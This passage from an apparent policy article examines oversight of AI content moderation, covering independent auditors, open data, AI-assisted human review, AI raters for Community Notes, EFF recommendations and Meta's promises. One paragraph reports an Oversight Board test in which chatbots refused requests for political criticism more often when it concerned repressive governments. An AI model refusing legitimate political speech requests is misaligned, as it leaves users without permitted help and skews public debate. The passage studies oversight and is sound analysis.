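This arrangement catches wrongful removals but few missed violations. It also fails if the reviewer sees the AI's verdict first and approves it, or if the evidence is missing. Evidence was usually missing in the disputes about suspended accounts covered by Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). The centre had nine times as many eligible cases in March 2026 as in April 2025, according to Courthouse News.

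Tech Policy Press reported that some of the centre's early rulings overturned decisions only because the platform had sent nothing. Such rulings give platforms a reason to cooperate, but they don't show whether the AI was wrong. Platforms would have to keep a suspended account's content until the appeal deadline had passed.

### Auditors who don't answer to the model's developers

The team that builds a model benefits from good results, so auditors should work for someone else, such as the company's board of directors. The auditors should choose the samples and keep the test posts secret from the developers. They could then catch faults in the measurements as well as in the model, for example when a change in labelling makes the error rate appear to fall.

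Rechecking one in 20 of the 1.5 million monthly judgements would take nine or ten more people. The bigger drawback for a company is giving up control over what the auditors find and publish.

Outside bodies have had some success. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* reports that Meta has implemented 75% of the Board's more than 300 recommendations. That is the Board's own count, and it gives minor changes the same weight as major ones.

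The Oversight Board has also begun to test AI models itself. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), it examined models from Meta and four other companies. MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that the models refused requests for political criticism more than twice as often when the criticism concerned repressive governments.

The Board could run this test because anyone can ask a chatbot questions. Nobody outside Meta can test its moderation models this way, so outside auditors need the company's permission or a legal right to access. EU law already requires yearly independent audits of very large platforms, but the platforms choose and pay the auditors.

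### Open data and code

Outsiders can find out a lot when a company publishes its data, as X does for Community Notes. De and colleagues ran X's own algorithm on the complete history of notes in less than a day, which let them score every version of the collaborative notes and identify the shortage of raters. Purnell used public files with 35.5 million ratings to identify two AI writers and found that raters had judged 32% and 46% of their notes with a final verdict helpful, compared with 68.5% for human notes. But the files didn't show who ran these programs or which models they used.

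Moderation decisions are harder to publish because removed posts can contain private information or illegal images, and details of how a model decides can help people evade it. A platform could instead give approved researchers secure access to a random sample of decisions, and publish the number of decisions by language, by rule and by whether a person was involved. Protecting privacy would take the most effort.

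Basic information about AI moderation is still missing. In June 2026 the Oversight Board asked Meta to disclose more about when it uses AI in moderation decisions and to give users an overview of their violations, penalties and appeal options, according to LatestLY (2026).

Open data is not enough if nobody examines it or if the company ignores the findings. X, for example, can leave collaborative notes short of raters even though anyone can see the shortage.

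### AI that helps people review

AI can also make human reviewers faster and more consistent. Kath and colleagues describe models that summarise long conversations, point to the relevant part of a policy and draft explanations for users. One system for online communities gave inconsistent verdicts but was good at finding passages that might break a rule. Other models check reviewers' work. In large randomised trials of academic peer review, AI feedback led reviewers to write more specific comments.

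The DeepMind results suggest that such a tool should show evidence but not a verdict. If a reviewer sees a persuasive draft of the reasons for removing a post, the draft may influence the decision it is supposed to explain.

AI could also look for decisions it disagrees with after a reviewer has made them. If the AI and the reviewer disagree on 8% of posts, sending those posts to a second person adds only 8% to the human work. This would catch many mistakes by tired reviewers and some by the AI, but not the mistakes that both make. The software costs little compared with the people, so the main risk is that a company treats faster reviewing as a reason to employ too few reviewers.

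### Should AI also rate Community Notes?

Volunteers can't rate all the notes that people and AI now write, so Purnell proposes that AI raters help them. Developers would train several models on past human ratings, each representing a different political perspective. The models would assess notes first so that people see promising ones sooner. Their ratings would count for less than human ones, be labeled in the public data and be checked regularly for bias. Purnell also wants to reward human raters, for instance with badges or free subscriptions, because he thinks that AI raters without human oversight could introduce biases that grow over time.

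Li and colleagues want humans to keep rating notes for the sake of public trust. To save raters' time, they would group nearly identical notes and reuse approved notes when the same claim appears again. They also suggest having two AI models debate a note in front of the rater, one attacking it and the other defending it. Jain and colleagues found that a debate between AI arguments did not change people's accuracy, so showing raters quotations from the sources may work better.

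The case for keeping the final decision human is stronger. An AI rater can only predict whether people with opposing views would agree on a note. X's AI writer already uses such predictions to choose its drafts, so the same weakness in prediction could let a bad note pass both draft selection and the final rating.

AI raters may also be too similar to each other. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature journals. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of human reviewers. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel hardly reduced the variety of opinions, but a panel of three AI reviewers missed about half of the specific criticisms human reviewers made.

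To keep people in charge, X would have to limit the combined weight of AI ratings, not just the weight of each one. If each AI rating counted a tenth as much as a human one, 200 of them would still count as much as 20 human ratings.

It would be safer to use AI ratings only to decide which notes human raters see first. This would keep most of the benefit Purnell wants. X should also show raters some low-ranked notes at random, or nobody would find the good ones that the AI misranked.

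### What the Electronic Frontier Foundation recommends

The digital rights group EFF published eight recommendations in July 2026 in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay—Accountability Must Keep Pace*. Six are for companies:

- Use automation to help human moderators, not to replace them.
- Tell people when and how automation affects decisions.
- Regularly audit automated systems for bias, especially in smaller languages, marginalised communities and conflict zones.
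- Let users appeal and explain the context, and have human moderators decide promptly.
- Regularly assess how moderation affects human rights, and publish the results.
- Audit outside vendors against the same principles.

The other two ask lawmakers not to require automated moderation, even indirectly, and not to dictate platforms' designs in order to favour or suppress particular expression.

EFF cites a leaked Meta document, according to which the company's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. That software is older than today's LLMs, so the figure is a poor guide to their accuracy, but it is still a good reason to audit each language separately.

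The recommendations on audits and appeals are sound but set no numerical thresholds. EFF also endorses the Santa Clara Principles, a set of moderation standards that allows automation only with "sufficiently high confidence" in its accuracy. Without a stated error rate or sample size, almost any company could claim to comply. A published standard for switching from people to AI that specified both would make the requirement testable.

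The recommendation not to replace moderators is easier to defend for satire, political speech and languages in which the AI performs badly than for violent videos that the AI recognises as reliably as people do.

### How Meta's promise compares

When Meta announced its new systems in March 2026, it said experts would "design, train, oversee, and evaluate" them. The table compares the announcement, including this promise, with the six arrangements.

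| Arrangement | What Meta promised | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing side by side | To switch once AI "consistently" does better, with no threshold and no rule for switching back | No, because Meta has published only headline results |
| Permanent audit group | Experts who evaluate the systems and measure performance | Partly: Meta publishes error estimates, but not the number of auditors or whether they see the AI's answer |
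| Human decisions | A "key role" for people in appeals against disabled accounts and reports to police | Partly: users can report what happened to them, but they can't see who decided |
| Separate auditors | Nothing specific | Partly, through audits under EU law |
| Open data and code | Nothing | There is no promise to verify |
| AI that helps reviewers | AI that helps people apply their judgement more consistently | No, because Meta hasn't described what reviewers see |

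Under Meta's promise, the same broad group of "experts" would handle both design and evaluation. Some of them may well work independently of the developers, but Meta doesn't say so.

The wording on appeals is also weaker than it first appears, because a "key role" could mean that a person studies the case from the beginning or that someone approves a list of AI recommendations. Four months after this promise, Constantin reported that appeals often went only to more AI.

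Meta could make the promise verifiable without revealing how its models work. It would have to publish the error rates a model must achieve before it replaces reviewers, and the size of the audit samples in each language. It could also report how many appeals a person decided before seeing the AI's answer.
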